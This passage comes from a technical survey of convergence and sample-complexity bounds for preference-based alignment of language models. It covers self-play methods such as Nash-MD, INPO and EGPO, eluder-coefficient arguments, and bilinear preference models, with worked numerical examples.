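If a whole answer counts as one action, SPO has H = 1 and M = K. Its bound is then the one derived above with a looser constant, and it drops below one half after about 18,400 rounds for 10^500 responses. If each token counts as an action, H is 100 and M is 100,000, and the bound drops below one half only after about 1.8 million rounds. Each distribution then covers only 100,000 tokens, but the algorithm must keep a separate distribution for each of the roughly 10^495 possible beginnings of an answer.

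Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T, for preferences with a clear favourite. The bound is proportional to the number of policies, which for one prompt is K. For K = 1,000 and a favourite that wins 55% of the time, this bound becomes smaller than √(ln K / (2T)) only after about 3.5 billion rounds. The algorithm can do much better than this bound. In the hidden-response example, if h wins 55% of its duels, every round multiplies the odds of h against all other responses combined by exp(0.05λ). With λ = 1 and 10^500 responses, h reaches half of the probability after about 23,000 rounds.

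Nash-MD begins each round by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, proportional to π_t(a)^(1−λβ) π₀(a)^(λβ). It then makes a multiplicative-weights update to this mixture, using win rates against the mixture itself. Munos and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by 1 − λβ and then adds at most 2λ². With a learning rate of λ = 2/(β(t + 2)) in round t, the divergence falls in proportion to 1/T. This bound does not depend on K or on the starting policy. The starting policy drops out because λβ = 1 in round zero, which makes the mixture equal to the reference policy.

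At β = 0.1, Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into a statement about win rates. After 160,000 rounds, the last policy's win rate against any opponent is within 0.05 of the equilibrium's, whatever K is. The equilibrium, however, is that of the regularised game. An opponent who always answers a pays a penalty of β ln(1/π₀(a)), so all that follows for the equilibrium's actual win rate is

P(equilibrium beats a) ≥ 1/2 − β ln(1/π₀(a))

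At β = 0.1, the right-hand side reaches zero when π₀(a) is about 0.7%, and a language model assigns almost every long answer a far lower probability. A guarantee against all responses therefore needs a much smaller β. With a uniform reference policy over 10^500 responses, β must be about 0.00002 to keep this loss to 0.025. Nash-MD's bound then requires about 14 trillion rounds to reduce the total gap to 0.05.

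Small reference probabilities can also appear directly in a bound. Munos and colleagues contrast Nash-MD with MTPO, a related method by Shani and colleagues, whose convergence speed depends on the inverse of the smallest non-zero reference probability. If the reference policy can produce every response, that inverse is at least K.

INPO measures win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture that Nash-MD uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that every response's probability under INPO's policies stays within a factor of exp(B) of its reference probability. Zhou and colleagues object that this assumption is unverified and hard to verify, but it holds with B = 1/β for exact updates that start from the reference policy. Before rescaling, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is a weighted sum of past win rates divided by β. The weights add up to at most one, so the log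 ratio lies between 0 and 1/β, and rescaling shifts it by at most 1/β. INPO's last-policy bound is then four times Nash-MD's. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold when a neural network only approximates the updates.

The constant D in INPO's other bound is the largest KL divergence between an allowed policy and the starting policy. It equals ln K when the starting policy is uniform and is larger otherwise. If the least likely 100-token answer has a probability of 10^−10 per token, D is about 2,300, twice the value for a uniform start. The bound depends only mildly on D, growing with its square root.

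EGPO uses an extragradient method. Each round, it makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy, then returns to the current policy and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. This damps the circling but requires two evaluations per round. The bound shrinks as (1 − λβ)^T, which Zhou and colleagues present as much faster than 1/T. However, their theorem limits λ to about 1/(2K), so the number of rounds required is proportional to K/β. With K = 10^500 responses and β = 0.1, each round reduces the bound by a fraction of only 5 × 10^−502.

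For exact updates, this limit is far stricter than necessary. The trial policy m and the new policy differ only because the update for m uses win rates against π_t, while the update for the new policy uses win rates against m. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the KL divergence from m to the new policy by (λ²/2) KL(m ‖ π_t) for any K. The divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − λβ if λ²/2 ≤ 1 − λβ, which holds for λ = 1/(1 + β). With this λ and β = 0.1, 73 rounds starting from the reference policy bring every win rate within 0.05 of the equilibrium's. With a uniform reference over 10^500 responses and the smaller β, reducing the unregularised gap to 0.05 takes about 630,000 rounds. Averaged multiplicative weights takes fewer, about 230,000, but this method only has to store the last policy.

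### Estimated win rates and neural networks

In practice nobody can calculate g_t for every response, so an algorithm works with estimates ĝ_t. The derivation for multiplicative weights still applies to the estimates if they lie between 0 and 1, but the bound gains two error terms. Against an opponent who always answers a, the average policy falls short of one half by at most

√(ln K / (2T)) + average of [g_t(a) − ĝ_t(a)] + average of [ĝ_t(π_t) − g_t(π_t)]

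where the averages run over rounds, and g_t(π_t) is the mean of g_t over responses drawn from the current policy. Samples from the current policy keep the last term small. They say little about the middle term, which is the error on the opponent's response. If the root-mean-square error on sampled responses is 0.001, the error on one particular response can be as large as 0.001/√p, where p is the probability that the policy produces it. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on that response, p has to be at least 0.04%.

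In the hidden-response example, when the policy almost never produces h, the sampled comparisons are all ties. An estimate of one half for every response fits those samples perfectly and is wrong only about h, so no update changes the policy.

Swamy and colleagues extend SPO to sampled comparisons by using Exp3's estimates, which are correct on average for every response. The average policy's gap still falls at a rate of about 1/√T, but because the proof uses Exp3's rate, the bound again depends on K outside the logarithm. For 10^500 responses, the guarantee is therefore vacuous, as it was for sparring.

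A neural network doesn't need to store a table of K probabilities, but the theorems above are about policies represented by such a table. Zhang and colleagues derive a loss function whose exact minimiser is INPO's next policy. They estimate this loss from labelled pairs that the current policy generates, so INPO does no deliberate exploration. With a finite number of pairs, the loss doesn't determine the probabilities of responses that never appear, so these depend on how the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues leave the finite-sample analysis to future work. They also point out that rescaling Nash-MD's geometric mixture exactly requires a sum over all possible responses, so the practical version samples from an approximation.

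Optimisation also introduces error. Many methods define the next policy as the minimiser of a loss, but developers take only a few gradient steps towards it, and the errors can accumulate over rounds. Zhou and colleagues avoid having to minimise a loss in each round by showing that each EGPO update equals a single gradient step on a suitable loss. The equivalence requires pairs drawn uniformly from all K responses, and a step size proportional to K, because each pair provides information about only two entries in the table.

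To avoid sampling gibberish, Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model at a high temperature, choosing each token from its ten most likely candidates. Each prompt then has at most 10^100 possible 100-token answers, rather than 10^500. This is a sensible way to find meaningful answers, but the proof does not cover the algorithm with this change.

Zhou and colleagues do track one kind of error. They add independent noise, with mean zero and a variance of at most about σ², to the win rate of every response, and prove that the KL divergence still converges, but only to within

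4σ² ln(3K)/β

At β = 0.1 and K = 10^500, the noise term is about 46,000σ². To reduce it to 0.005, which corresponds to an error of 0.05 in win rates, an algorithm that averages individual labels would need about 2.3 million comparisons per response for each evaluation. The noise term grows only logarithmically with K, but the assumption requires a fresh estimate for each of the 10^500 responses. In the bound on the regularised duality gap, the noise term is also multiplied by K². Zhou and colleagues leave function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work.

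Horwitz and colleagues analyse sampling error in a broader class of games, in which players may care about bad outcomes as well as average win rates. With exact updates, their extragradient method converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate. With sampled updates, it reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. Most measures of risk also have no unbiased estimator, which leaves an error that a smaller step size can't remove. Horwitz and colleagues correct for this with a second, faster process that tracks the bias, leaving only the ordinary sampling variance. Their analysis, too, starts from a finite set of responses. Controlling the error on unsampled responses requires an assumption that connects their win rates to those of the responses in the data.

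## Proofs that assume smooth preferences or a limited class of preference functions

The simplest way to infer the win rates of untried responses from tried ones is to assume that similar responses have similar win rates. A more flexible assumption is that the preference function belongs to a known class, such as functions linear in certain features of the two responses. Under either assumption, the bounds depend on a measure of how complicated the preferences can be instead of on K. Both assumptions also allow infinite action spaces, where a von Neumann winner does not always exist.

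### An infinite game without a winner

If there are infinitely many responses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the larger number always wins, then every policy has a gap of one half. Any policy puts at least 99% of its probability on numbers below some limit, so an opponent who answers with a number above that limit wins at least 99% of the time. The same argument works for any other percentage below 100. Even a learner who knows the preference function therefore has a regret of T/2.

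If the responses are numbered only up to K, response K wins. A labeller who always prefers the longer of two answers creates the same kind of game. A length limit gives that game a winner, and raising the limit changes which answers win.

A winner exists if the preference function is continuous and the action space is compact (closed and bounded, when actions are described by finitely many numbers). The proof covers the space with a fine grid. The game on the grid points is finite, so it has a winner, and by continuity that policy's win rate against any action in the full space is at most slightly below half. As the grid becomes finer, compactness ensures that some sequence of these policies converges, and by continuity the limit wins at least half the time against every action. Irving Glicksberg proved a more general version in 1952.

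Neither continuity nor compactness alone guarantees a winner. A Bradley-Terry model on the whole real line, with the action itself as the reward, is continuous but has no winner, because a large enough number beats any given policy almost every time. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact, but a game on it has no winner if the larger number always wins except that 1 loses to everything, because a number just below 1 then beats any given policy almost every time.

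### Smooth preferences on a grid

Suppose each action is a point in the m-dimensional unit cube. A preference function is Lipschitz if moving one action by a distance r changes its win rate against any opponent by at most a constant times r. Here the constant is one, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate.

A grid with cells of side s has s^(−m) cells. The learner runs sparring on the cell centres, which costs a regret of about √(s^(−m)T). An opponent can choose actions between the centres, but every action is within s/2 of one, so this freedom adds at most s/2 to the gap in each round. Without constants, the total is

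sT + √(s^(−m)T)

Making the grid coarser increases the first term and decreases the second. The two terms are equal when s = T^(−1/(m+2)), which gives regret of order T^((m+1)/(m+2)).

After T duels over an m-dimensional action space, the average policy's gap is of order T^(−1/(m+2)), so reaching a gap of ε takes about (1/ε)^(m+2) duels. With constants set to one, a gap of 0.1 takes 10^4 duels for a machine with two adjustable settings and 10^22 for one with twenty. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many duels with two settings and about four million times as many with twenty.

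No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth for all Lipschitz preferences. Suppose one hidden cell has a small peak, so that actions near its centre win slightly more often and all other actions tie. A peak of height ε and slope one fits in a cell of side 2ε, and the cube contains (1/(2ε))^m such cells. This is the hidden-response example with cells in place of responses. For m = 20 and ε = 0.1, there are about 10^14 cells, and the earlier lower bound implies that guaranteeing an expected gap below 0.05 takes at least 2 × 10^14 duels.

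To apply this method to a language model, a developer would have to represent each answer as a point, with nearby points having similar win rates. Numerical representations of text often have a thousand dimensions or more. With m = 1,000, the bound is vacuous until T exceeds 2^1002, or about 4 × 10^301. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because inserting the word "not" or changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

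### Continuous duels that assume a utility

Most theorems about duels over continuous action spaces assume more than smooth preferences. They assume that each action has a utility, or hidden score, and that the win rate between two actions depends only on the difference between their utilities. This rules out cycles and makes it easier to prove that a winner exists, since a continuous utility on a compact space has a maximum.

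Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, replace the dimension m of the cube with the zooming dimension z. The zooming dimension is z if, for every ε, about ε^(−z) balls of radius ε are enough to cover the actions that the best action beats by a margin of at most ε. The regret is then of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)) up to logarithms. If the utility falls with the square of the distance from its peak, the good actions lie within about √ε of the peak, so z = m/2. In twenty dimensions, reaching a gap of 0.1 would then take about 10^12 duels instead of 10^22. If the utility falls in proportion to the distance, z is zero. But covering the good actions can still take about 2^m balls, or a million in twenty dimensions, so the constant in the regret bound still depends on the dimension.

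The algorithm divides the cube into regions and compares sampled actions from each region with the same reference action, because win rates against different reference actions aren't comparable. It then discards regions that do clearly worse than the best region, splits the others into smaller ones, and takes the next reference action from the region that did best.

This procedure can fail when preferences are cyclic. In the three-response cycle with A as the reference, C beats A 75% of the time and B beats A only 35% of the time. An algorithm of this kind would eventually discard B, although the von Neumann winner assigns B a probability of one half.

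If the utility is concave, a learner can find the best action by local search, because any local maximum is also a global one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method by Yue and Joachims that compares the current action with a nearby one in a random direction. Over T duels, its expected regret, which adds the shortfalls of both actions, is at most 2T^(3/4)√(10RmL), where R is the radius of the action space, m is its dimension, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the win rates. With R = L = 1 and m = 20, the bound on average regret per duel falls to 0.1 after about 6.4 billion duels. The regret of Kumagai's method grows more slowly with T, but under stronger assumptions.

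| Assumption | Does it require a utility? | Regret after T duels, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz preferences | No | T^((m+1)/(m+2)) |
| Lipschitz utility with zooming dimension z | Yes | T^((z+1)/(z+2)) |
| Concave utility | Yes | √m × T^(3/4) |
| Smooth, strongly concave utility | Yes | √(T log T), for fixed m |

Kernel methods describe smoothness more flexibly. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two actions, and its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) contains the functions built from weighted sums of these similarities. Functions that vary gently have small norms in this space. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes a utility whose norm is at most a known constant, and notes that common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a compact set. But a close approximation may need a very large norm, so bounding the norm still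 restricts the utility. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also assumes a utility in a known RKHS.

Both papers use a "dueling kernel", which measures the similarity of two comparisons, x against x′ and y against y′. It follows from the assumption that only differences in utility matter. Up to scaling, it is

k(x, y) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) + k(x′, y′)

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) applies kernel methods to language models. It assumes that both the reward and the Borda score are smooth, a stronger condition than a smooth reward alone. If the Borda score averages over all 10^500 strings, every sensible answer scores close to one, so the score hardly distinguishes good answers from mediocre ones.

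A kernel can also describe preferences that don't come from a utility function. For example, the kernel k(x, y)k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′)k(x′, y) changes sign when x and x′ are swapped, as a win rate minus one half must, and it allows cyclic preferences. With a finite number of features, it gives the bilinear preferences of the next section. More general proofs allow any class of preference functions and use a measure of how hard the class is to learn.

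### The eluder coefficient

A class of preference functions can be hard to learn even when the logarithm of its size is small. For example, the class of all hidden-response functions has only K members, one for each possible h. It is hard to learn because its functions can agree on every past duel and disagree on the next one.

The eluder coefficient measures this difficulty. Suppose that a learner has fitted a function P̂ to its data and is about to compare policies π and π′. Ye and colleagues define an information ratio, whose square is the largest value, over all functions P in the class, of

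[P(π beats π′) − P̂(π beats π′)]² / (λ + squared differences between P and P̂ on past comparisons)

The numerator is how much P and P̂ disagree about the new comparison. The denominator adds up their average squared disagreement under the policies of each past round, and λ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is large if some P is close to P̂ on the past comparisons but far from it on the new one. The eluder coefficient d is the largest sum of min(1, ratio²) over T rounds that any choice of policies can produce.

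In the three-response cycle, suppose the learner already has the win rates of A against B and of B against C. These determine the win rate of C against A if the class contains only Bradley-Terry models, but if the class contains all preference functions, the third win rate could be anything.

Now suppose that win rates are linear in p features of a pair:

P(a beats b) = 1/2 + θ·φ(a, b)

where φ(a, b) is a known list of p numbers and θ is an unknown list of p weights. For any number of responses, p comparisons in independent directions determine θ, apart from noise. To bound d, let Σ be the p × p matrix that sums φφᵀ over past comparisons, starting from a small multiple μ of the identity matrix. The squared ratio for a new comparison with features φ is at most g = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, and adding the comparison to Σ multiplies its determinant by 1 + g.

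The determinant starts at μ^p. If each φ has length at most one, it cannot exceed (μ + T/p)^p after T rounds, so the sum of ln(1 + g) is at most p ln(1 + T/(pμ)). Because min(1, g) is at most 2 ln(1 + g),

d ≤ 2p ln(1 + T/(pμ))

For linear features, d is therefore of order p up to a logarithm, even with infinitely many responses. A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in p features has a similar bound, but Ye and colleagues' proof introduces an extra factor of about (1 + exp(B))², where B bounds the size of the reward weights. At B = 5, this factor is about 22,000.

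An unrestricted K × K preference matrix is the linear case with one feature for each pair of actions, so p = K(K − 1)/2. Its eluder coefficient d is also of order K². If the learner tries every pair once, then at each new pair some function agrees with P̂ on all earlier pairs and differs from it by at least 1/2 on the new one. Each pair therefore adds 1 to the sum when λ ≤ 1/4.

### From two copies of an environment to a class of preferences

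Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study H-step tasks in which a person compares two complete attempts. They turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game with two copies of the environment. Each player acts in one copy without seeing the other, and the only reward is the result of the comparison at the end. An equilibrium strategy in this game is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

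If preferences depend only on the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each player can learn independently, as in sparring, using an algorithm for environments with changing rewards. With S states, A actions per step and H steps, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε bounds the duality gap, which is twice the gap used here. For 1,000 states, ten actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^15 attempts, which is huge but far fewer than the 10^100 possible action sequences.

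The improvement comes from sequences that pass through the same states. It disappears for a language model, because the state is the text so far and each answer ends in a different state. S is then at least K, and the bound is vacuous. Wang and colleagues also cover environments with infinitely many states, if their transitions and rewards are linear in p features. That bound is of order p^7H^14/ε^7, which is 10^28 for p = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

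Their third result allows preferences to depend on the whole attempt and assumes a known class of preference functions. The learner keeps the functions that explain the labels almost as well as the best one, and plans optimistically among them. Learning the preferences then takes

d ln|class| / ε²

attempts, up to constants and logarithms, where |class| is the number of functions in the class and d is the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is a close relative of the coefficient above, and counts the longest sequence of comparisons in which each can still surprise the learner. Learning how the environment works adds a separate term, but this term disappears for a language model, because adding a token always has the same known effect.

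In the proof, the remaining functions fit the past labels to within a squared error of about ln|class|, so each round's error on a new comparison is at most about that round's information ratio times √(ln|class|). The squared ratios add up to at most d, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the ratios over T rounds add up to at most √(dT). The total error is therefore at most about √(dT ln|class|), and dividing by T gives the bound on the duality gap.

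Mao, Fan and colleagues' *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* defines a version of the eluder dimension for comparisons of whole trajectories and proves that regret grows as √T for general function classes. In environments with p linear features, this dimension is of order pH. The bounds don't contain the number of actions, but a class with a small eluder dimension excludes most preference functions on a large action space.

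### A main policy and an exploring opponent

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues plans optimistically with an entire set of preference functions, which is hard to do with neural networks. Ye and colleagues separate finding a good policy from exploring. Their algorithm works in batches, because retraining a language model after every label would be too expensive. In each batch, it

1. fits a preference function P̂ to all the labels so far;
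2. computes a main policy, the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game for P̂;
3. finds an exploring opponent, the policy with the highest information ratio against the main policy;
4. collects n labels on pairs with one response from each policy.

After T batches, it picks the best of the T main policies using a validation set.

The exploring opponent looks for responses that might beat the main policy even if the fitted function doesn't show it. It doesn't have to be a good policy itself. In the hidden-response example, the main policy may never produce h, but the exploring opponent keeps trying responses whose outcomes the data don't determine.

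In the proof, the main policy has no gap in the fitted game, so any true gap must come from an error in P̂ about the main policy's worst opponent. This error is at most the information ratio for that opponent multiplied by a measure of how badly P̂ can fit the past labels. No opponent has a higher ratio than the exploring one. The squared ratios add up to at most d, so with T = 2d batches at least one of them is at most 1/2. Write L for ln(2T|class|/δ). In that batch, the main policy's gap is at most

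3√(2TL/n)

Setting this equal to ε gives n = 18TL/ε² labels per batch. The total over 2d batches is then

72 d²L / ε²

so up to logarithms the algorithm needs about 72 d² ln|class| / ε² comparisons. For d = 1,000, ln|class| near 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10^12 comparisons, in 2,000 batches of 3.6 billion each. The number of responses appears only through d and ln|class|, so the theorem isn't vacuous for a large K, but no developer could collect that many human labels.

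These values describe a fairly simple class of preference functions. Ye and colleagues' choice of n makes λ equal to ε²/9. With that λ and weights that differ by at most one in length, the bound for linear features keeps d near 1,000 only for about 50 features or fewer.

Part of the count seems to come from the proof. The proof bounds the fitting error separately for each batch and adds up the T bounds, which puts a factor of T inside the square root. For a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues bound the total error over all comparisons by a single logarithm. If that also worked here, the count would fall by a factor of 2d, to about 3.6 billion. Wang and colleagues' bound is already linear in d and gives about 10^8 for the same values, ignoring constants and logarithms.

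For an unstructured finite list of responses, both bounds are much worse than sparring's. With a thousand responses, d is about 500,000, and ln|class| is roughly a million if win rates are rounded to about one decimal place. Ye and colleagues' formula then gives about 2 × 10^21 comparisons, while sparring needs about 100,000, up to a constant factor. Unlike the analysis of sparring, the eluder argument counts every pair whose win rate the learner could still mispredict.

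The theorem guarantees a small gap for only one of the T main policies and does not identify it. A validation set doesn't fully solve this problem, because it can measure win rates only against chosen opponents, while the gap depends on the worst possible opponent. The proof bounds every main policy's gap by a multiple of its batch's information ratio, so a better rule would be to return the policy from the batch with the lowest ratio.

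The theorem uses the KL-regularised gap, but the count does not depend on the KL weight. Proofs that make more use of the KL penalty give regret bounds that grow only logarithmically in T.

### Realisability and the equilibrium oracle

Both theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true preference function belongs to the class. Without it, more data may not help. For example, in the three-response cycle, a learner that uses a KL weight close to zero and is restricted to Bradley-Terry models keeps answering C, and its gap stays at 0.10 however many evenly distributed comparisons it collects.

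A larger class makes realisability more plausible but is harder to learn, and in the limit it contains every K × K preference matrix. Classes of neural networks can be hard to learn in the same way. Suppose the class includes utilities computed by a single neuron whose output is zero except for inputs close to one direction. The number of well-separated directions in m dimensions grows exponentially with m, and the neuron could respond to any one of them. This is another hidden-response problem, so d also grows exponentially with m. Trained networks may behave more regularly than this, but a worst-case bound must also cover networks that don't.

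Ye and colleagues also assume an equilibrium oracle, a routine that returns the exact equilibrium of the regularised game for any preference function in the class. They count the labels needed but not the oracle's computation. The exact algorithms in the previous section could serve as the oracle for a short list of responses, but not for 10^500 responses. In practice, they replace the oracle with a self-play training loss whose exact minimiser is the equilibrium.

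Finding the exploring opponent is also difficult because it requires searching over all policies and all functions in the class. Ye and colleagues prove that the search can leave out policies too far from the main policy in KL divergence, because the main policy's worst opponent is never among them. But the information ratio has no closed form for neural networks, so in practice Ye and colleagues draw several responses from the main policy, hold a tournament between them and use the winner as the exploring opponent's response.

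This version looks for responses that are likely to win, whereas the proof requires responses whose outcome is uncertain. It also stays close to the main policy. With four samples per prompt, as in the experiments, ranked by a reward, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. If the main policy produces a response with probability 10^−50, the chance that it appears among the four samples is at most 4 × 10^−50, so the practical algorithm will almost certainly never test it, even if it beats every other response.

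## Proofs for bilinear preference models

A bilinear preference model describes each response by a list of d numbers, its features, and calculates every win rate from the features of the two responses. The learner only has to estimate one d × d matrix, so the bounds don't depend on K, the number of responses, but they grow steeply with d. They can be informative when there are only a few features. A language model's internal representation of a text has thousands, which makes the bounds vacuous for any number of comparisons that people could make.

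### A cycle in two dimensions

Lee and colleagues study the generalised bilinear preference model,

P(a beats b given x) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b))

Here φ(a) is the feature vector of response a to prompt x, with norm at most one. The learner knows φ(a) in advance but does not know the matrix Θ. The link function μ turns the value of the bilinear form into a probability. It can be the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model, or μ(z) = 1/2 + z.

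Θ is skew-symmetric, so transposing it reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping a and b therefore reverses the sign of φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), which makes the probability that a beats b and the probability that b beats a add up to one. The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even, and the model limits the rank of Θ to 2r. When r is small, only a few combinations of the features affect preferences.

Two features are enough for the three-response cycle. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−0.4, 0.6) and C = (0, −1), use the linear link, and choose Θ so that

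P(a beats b) = 1/2 + 0.25 × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

For A against B, the bracket is 1 × 0.6 − 0 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so A wins with probability 0.65. In the same way, B beats C with probability 0.60 and C beats A with probability 0.75.

The bracket equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from a to b. A response therefore beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. A is at 0°, B at about 124° and C at 270°, so each response beats the next one round the circle. Two dimensions (r = 1) are therefore enough for cycles, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models with more than two dimensions as able to represent them.

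*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has features (r(a), 1), up to scaling. The bracket is then r(a) − r(b). These points all lie on a line to one side of the origin, so no chain of wins can go around the origin and return to its start.

With the linear link, a policy's win rates depend only on its average feature vector. The von Neumann winner chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its average feature vector is (0, 0), so its win rate against every response is 1/2. In general, a mixture of at most d + 1 responses can match the average feature vector of any larger mixture. So if a von Neumann winner exists, some winner mixes at most d + 1 responses, even if K is infinite.

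Zhang and colleagues prove that a bilinear model with 2K features can represent any preferences among K responses. But the bounds depend on the number of features, d, so a model that general would make them depend on K again.

### Bilinear models of human preferences

Zhang and colleagues also built a bilinear preference model for language models, the General Preference embedding Model. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and an added layer turns its final hidden state into an embedding, a short vector of two to eight numbers. A fixed skew-symmetric matrix combines two embeddings into the log-odds that one response beats the other. A second added component adjusts the weight of each pair of dimensions based on the prompt. Comparing K responses takes K passes through the language model, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs about K² passes.

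If the added layer is linear, the embedding is Wφ(a), where φ(a) is the hidden state and W is a matrix. If the weights were also the same for every prompt and embeddings were not rescaled to unit length, this would be the model of Lee and colleagues, who use one fixed Θ for all prompts. Then d would be the size of the hidden state, in the thousands for many language models, and 2r would be the size of the embedding, so r would be between one and four.

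Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and bilinear models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With the smaller base model, Gemma-2B-it, the Bradley-Terry version averaged 74.9% and the best bilinear version 82.3%. With the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 90.6% and 91.9%, and the Bradley-Terry version did slightly better on reasoning tasks than all four bilinear versions. The gains suggest that the extra dimensions help a small model fit the data, but they are not evidence that cycles are common, because each RewardBench item compares only two responses and so cannot contain a cycle.

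Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on four datasets of cyclic preferences, which they constructed from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by AI. The bilinear model predicted 100% of the choices and the Bradley-Terry model between 50% and 63%. No ranking of three responses can agree with more than two of the three choices in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model could not have scored above 67%. The perfect scores show that the bilinear model can represent cycles, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new prompts, because the test pairs, though different from the training pairs, came from the same dataset.

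*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a later training method on the same embeddings. It traces the bilinear form to work that generalised von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, to allow cyclic preferences.

### Why the gap shrinks with the square of the error

Suppose that a learner has an estimate Θ̂ of Θ and plays the equilibrium π̂ of the regularised game for that estimate. Write E for the error Θ − Θ̂, and e² for the average squared length of Eφ(a) over responses a drawn from π̂. For a KL penalty with weight β and a logistic link, the central theorem of Lee and colleagues gives

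gap(π̂) ≤ (1/4 + 1/(8β)) e²

This bound applies to the regularised gap. Without the penalty, the same method gives a bound proportional to e, which shrinks much more slowly as the estimate improves.

To prove the theorem, let π̃ be the strongest opponent of π̂ in the true game. In the fitted game, π̂ scores at least one half against every opponent. The KL terms are the same in both games and cancel, so the gap is at most the difference between the fitted and true win rates of π̂ against π̃. Apart from a second-order term of at most e²/8, this difference is the average of φ(a)ᵀEφ(b) times the slope of the link, where a is drawn from π̂ and b from π̃. The slope of the logistic link never exceeds 1/4, so this average is at most e/4.

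Skew-symmetry gives a better bound. π̂ wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself in both games, so the errors cancel. The error against π̃ can therefore be large only if π̃ differs from π̂. This error contributes at most De/4, where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities.

The penalty in turn limits D. Strong convexity means that the opponent's objective curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola around its minimum. The minimum is at π̃, where the value is one half minus the gap, and at π̂ the value is exactly one half. Hence the gap is at least βD²/2, and D is at most √(2 gap/β). Substituting this gives

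gap ≤ (e/4) √(2 gap/β) + e²/8

The gap now appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the theorem. (The main text of the paper prints D instead of D² in the convexity step, but its appendix has the correct version.)

At β = 0.1, the squared bound limits the gap to 0.015 when the error e is 0.1, and to 0.00015 when e is 0.01. The bound that doesn't use the penalty gives 0.026 and 0.0025. The squared bound is smaller only when e is below about 2β. An earlier example needed a β of 0.00002 to make the regularised equilibrium nearly unbeatable, and at that β, e would have to be below about 0.00004.

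The proof uses no property of the KL penalty except strong convexity, so the theorem also covers other strongly convex penalties, including some that favour policies with few responses. Earlier proofs relied on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

### Greedy sampling

In each round, greedy sampling fits Θ̂ to all the labels so far and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. It draws one response from this equilibrium and the other from a fixed exploration policy ρ. Only the equilibrium policies count towards the regret. This is the stronger kind of regret, in which the opponent can adapt to each round's policy.

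The exploration policy must cover every direction in feature space, because an opponent might use a direction that the data leave uncertain. Lee and colleagues measure coverage by C_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ over responses drawn from ρ. The average squared component of the features along any direction is therefore at least C_min. They assume that C_min is positive and call this assumption feature diversity. Feature vectors have length at most one, so the matrix's d eigenvalues sum to at most one, and C_min is at most 1/d.

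In the three-response cycle, a policy that picks A half the time and C half the time has C_min = 1/2, the best possible value for two features. Comparisons between A and C are enough to estimate the only unknown number in Θ, which is 0.25. That number also determines the win rates of B, which the learner has never tried.

With high probability, and up to constant factors, the regret of greedy sampling is at most the smaller of

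d⁴ (log T)² / (β κ C_min) and d² √T log T / √(κ C_min)

where κ is the smallest slope of the link over the values that the model allows. Θ has d² entries, so the squared error of the fit on past comparisons is of order d² log T. The determinant argument from the eluder coefficient contributes another factor of d² log T when the proof adds up the uncertainty over all rounds. The factor 1/C_min pays for the step from the responses that ρ picks to the worst direction an opponent could use. The √T bound follows from the version of the gap theorem without β, so it also holds when there is no penalty.

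Earlier bounds for greedy sampling don't need feature diversity, but they contain a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

### Explore-then-commit and low rank

The analysis of greedy sampling does not use the rank of Θ. A skew-symmetric matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million free parameters, but only 8,189 if its rank is two. A learner that exploits low rank might therefore need far fewer comparisons.

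Bounds based on the eluder dimension cannot fully exploit low rank. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a linear link, this dimension is of order d² even when r = 1. Consider a rank-two matrix whose only non-zero entries are those for the pair of features i and j. Among comparisons between responses that each have a single feature, only the comparison of i with j reveals these entries. There are d(d − 1)/2 such pairs, so a learner may face that many comparisons in sequence without being able to predict any of them from the earlier ones.

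Explore-then-commit spreads its comparisons over all directions instead. For T₀ rounds it draws both responses from ρ. It then fits Θ̂ with a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which favours matrices of low rank, and plays the equilibrium for Θ̂ in all remaining rounds. Ignoring logarithms and κ, the squared error of the estimate is at most of order r/(C_min⁴T₀). By the gap theorem, the total regret is then at most about

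T₀ + rT / (β C_min⁴ T₀)

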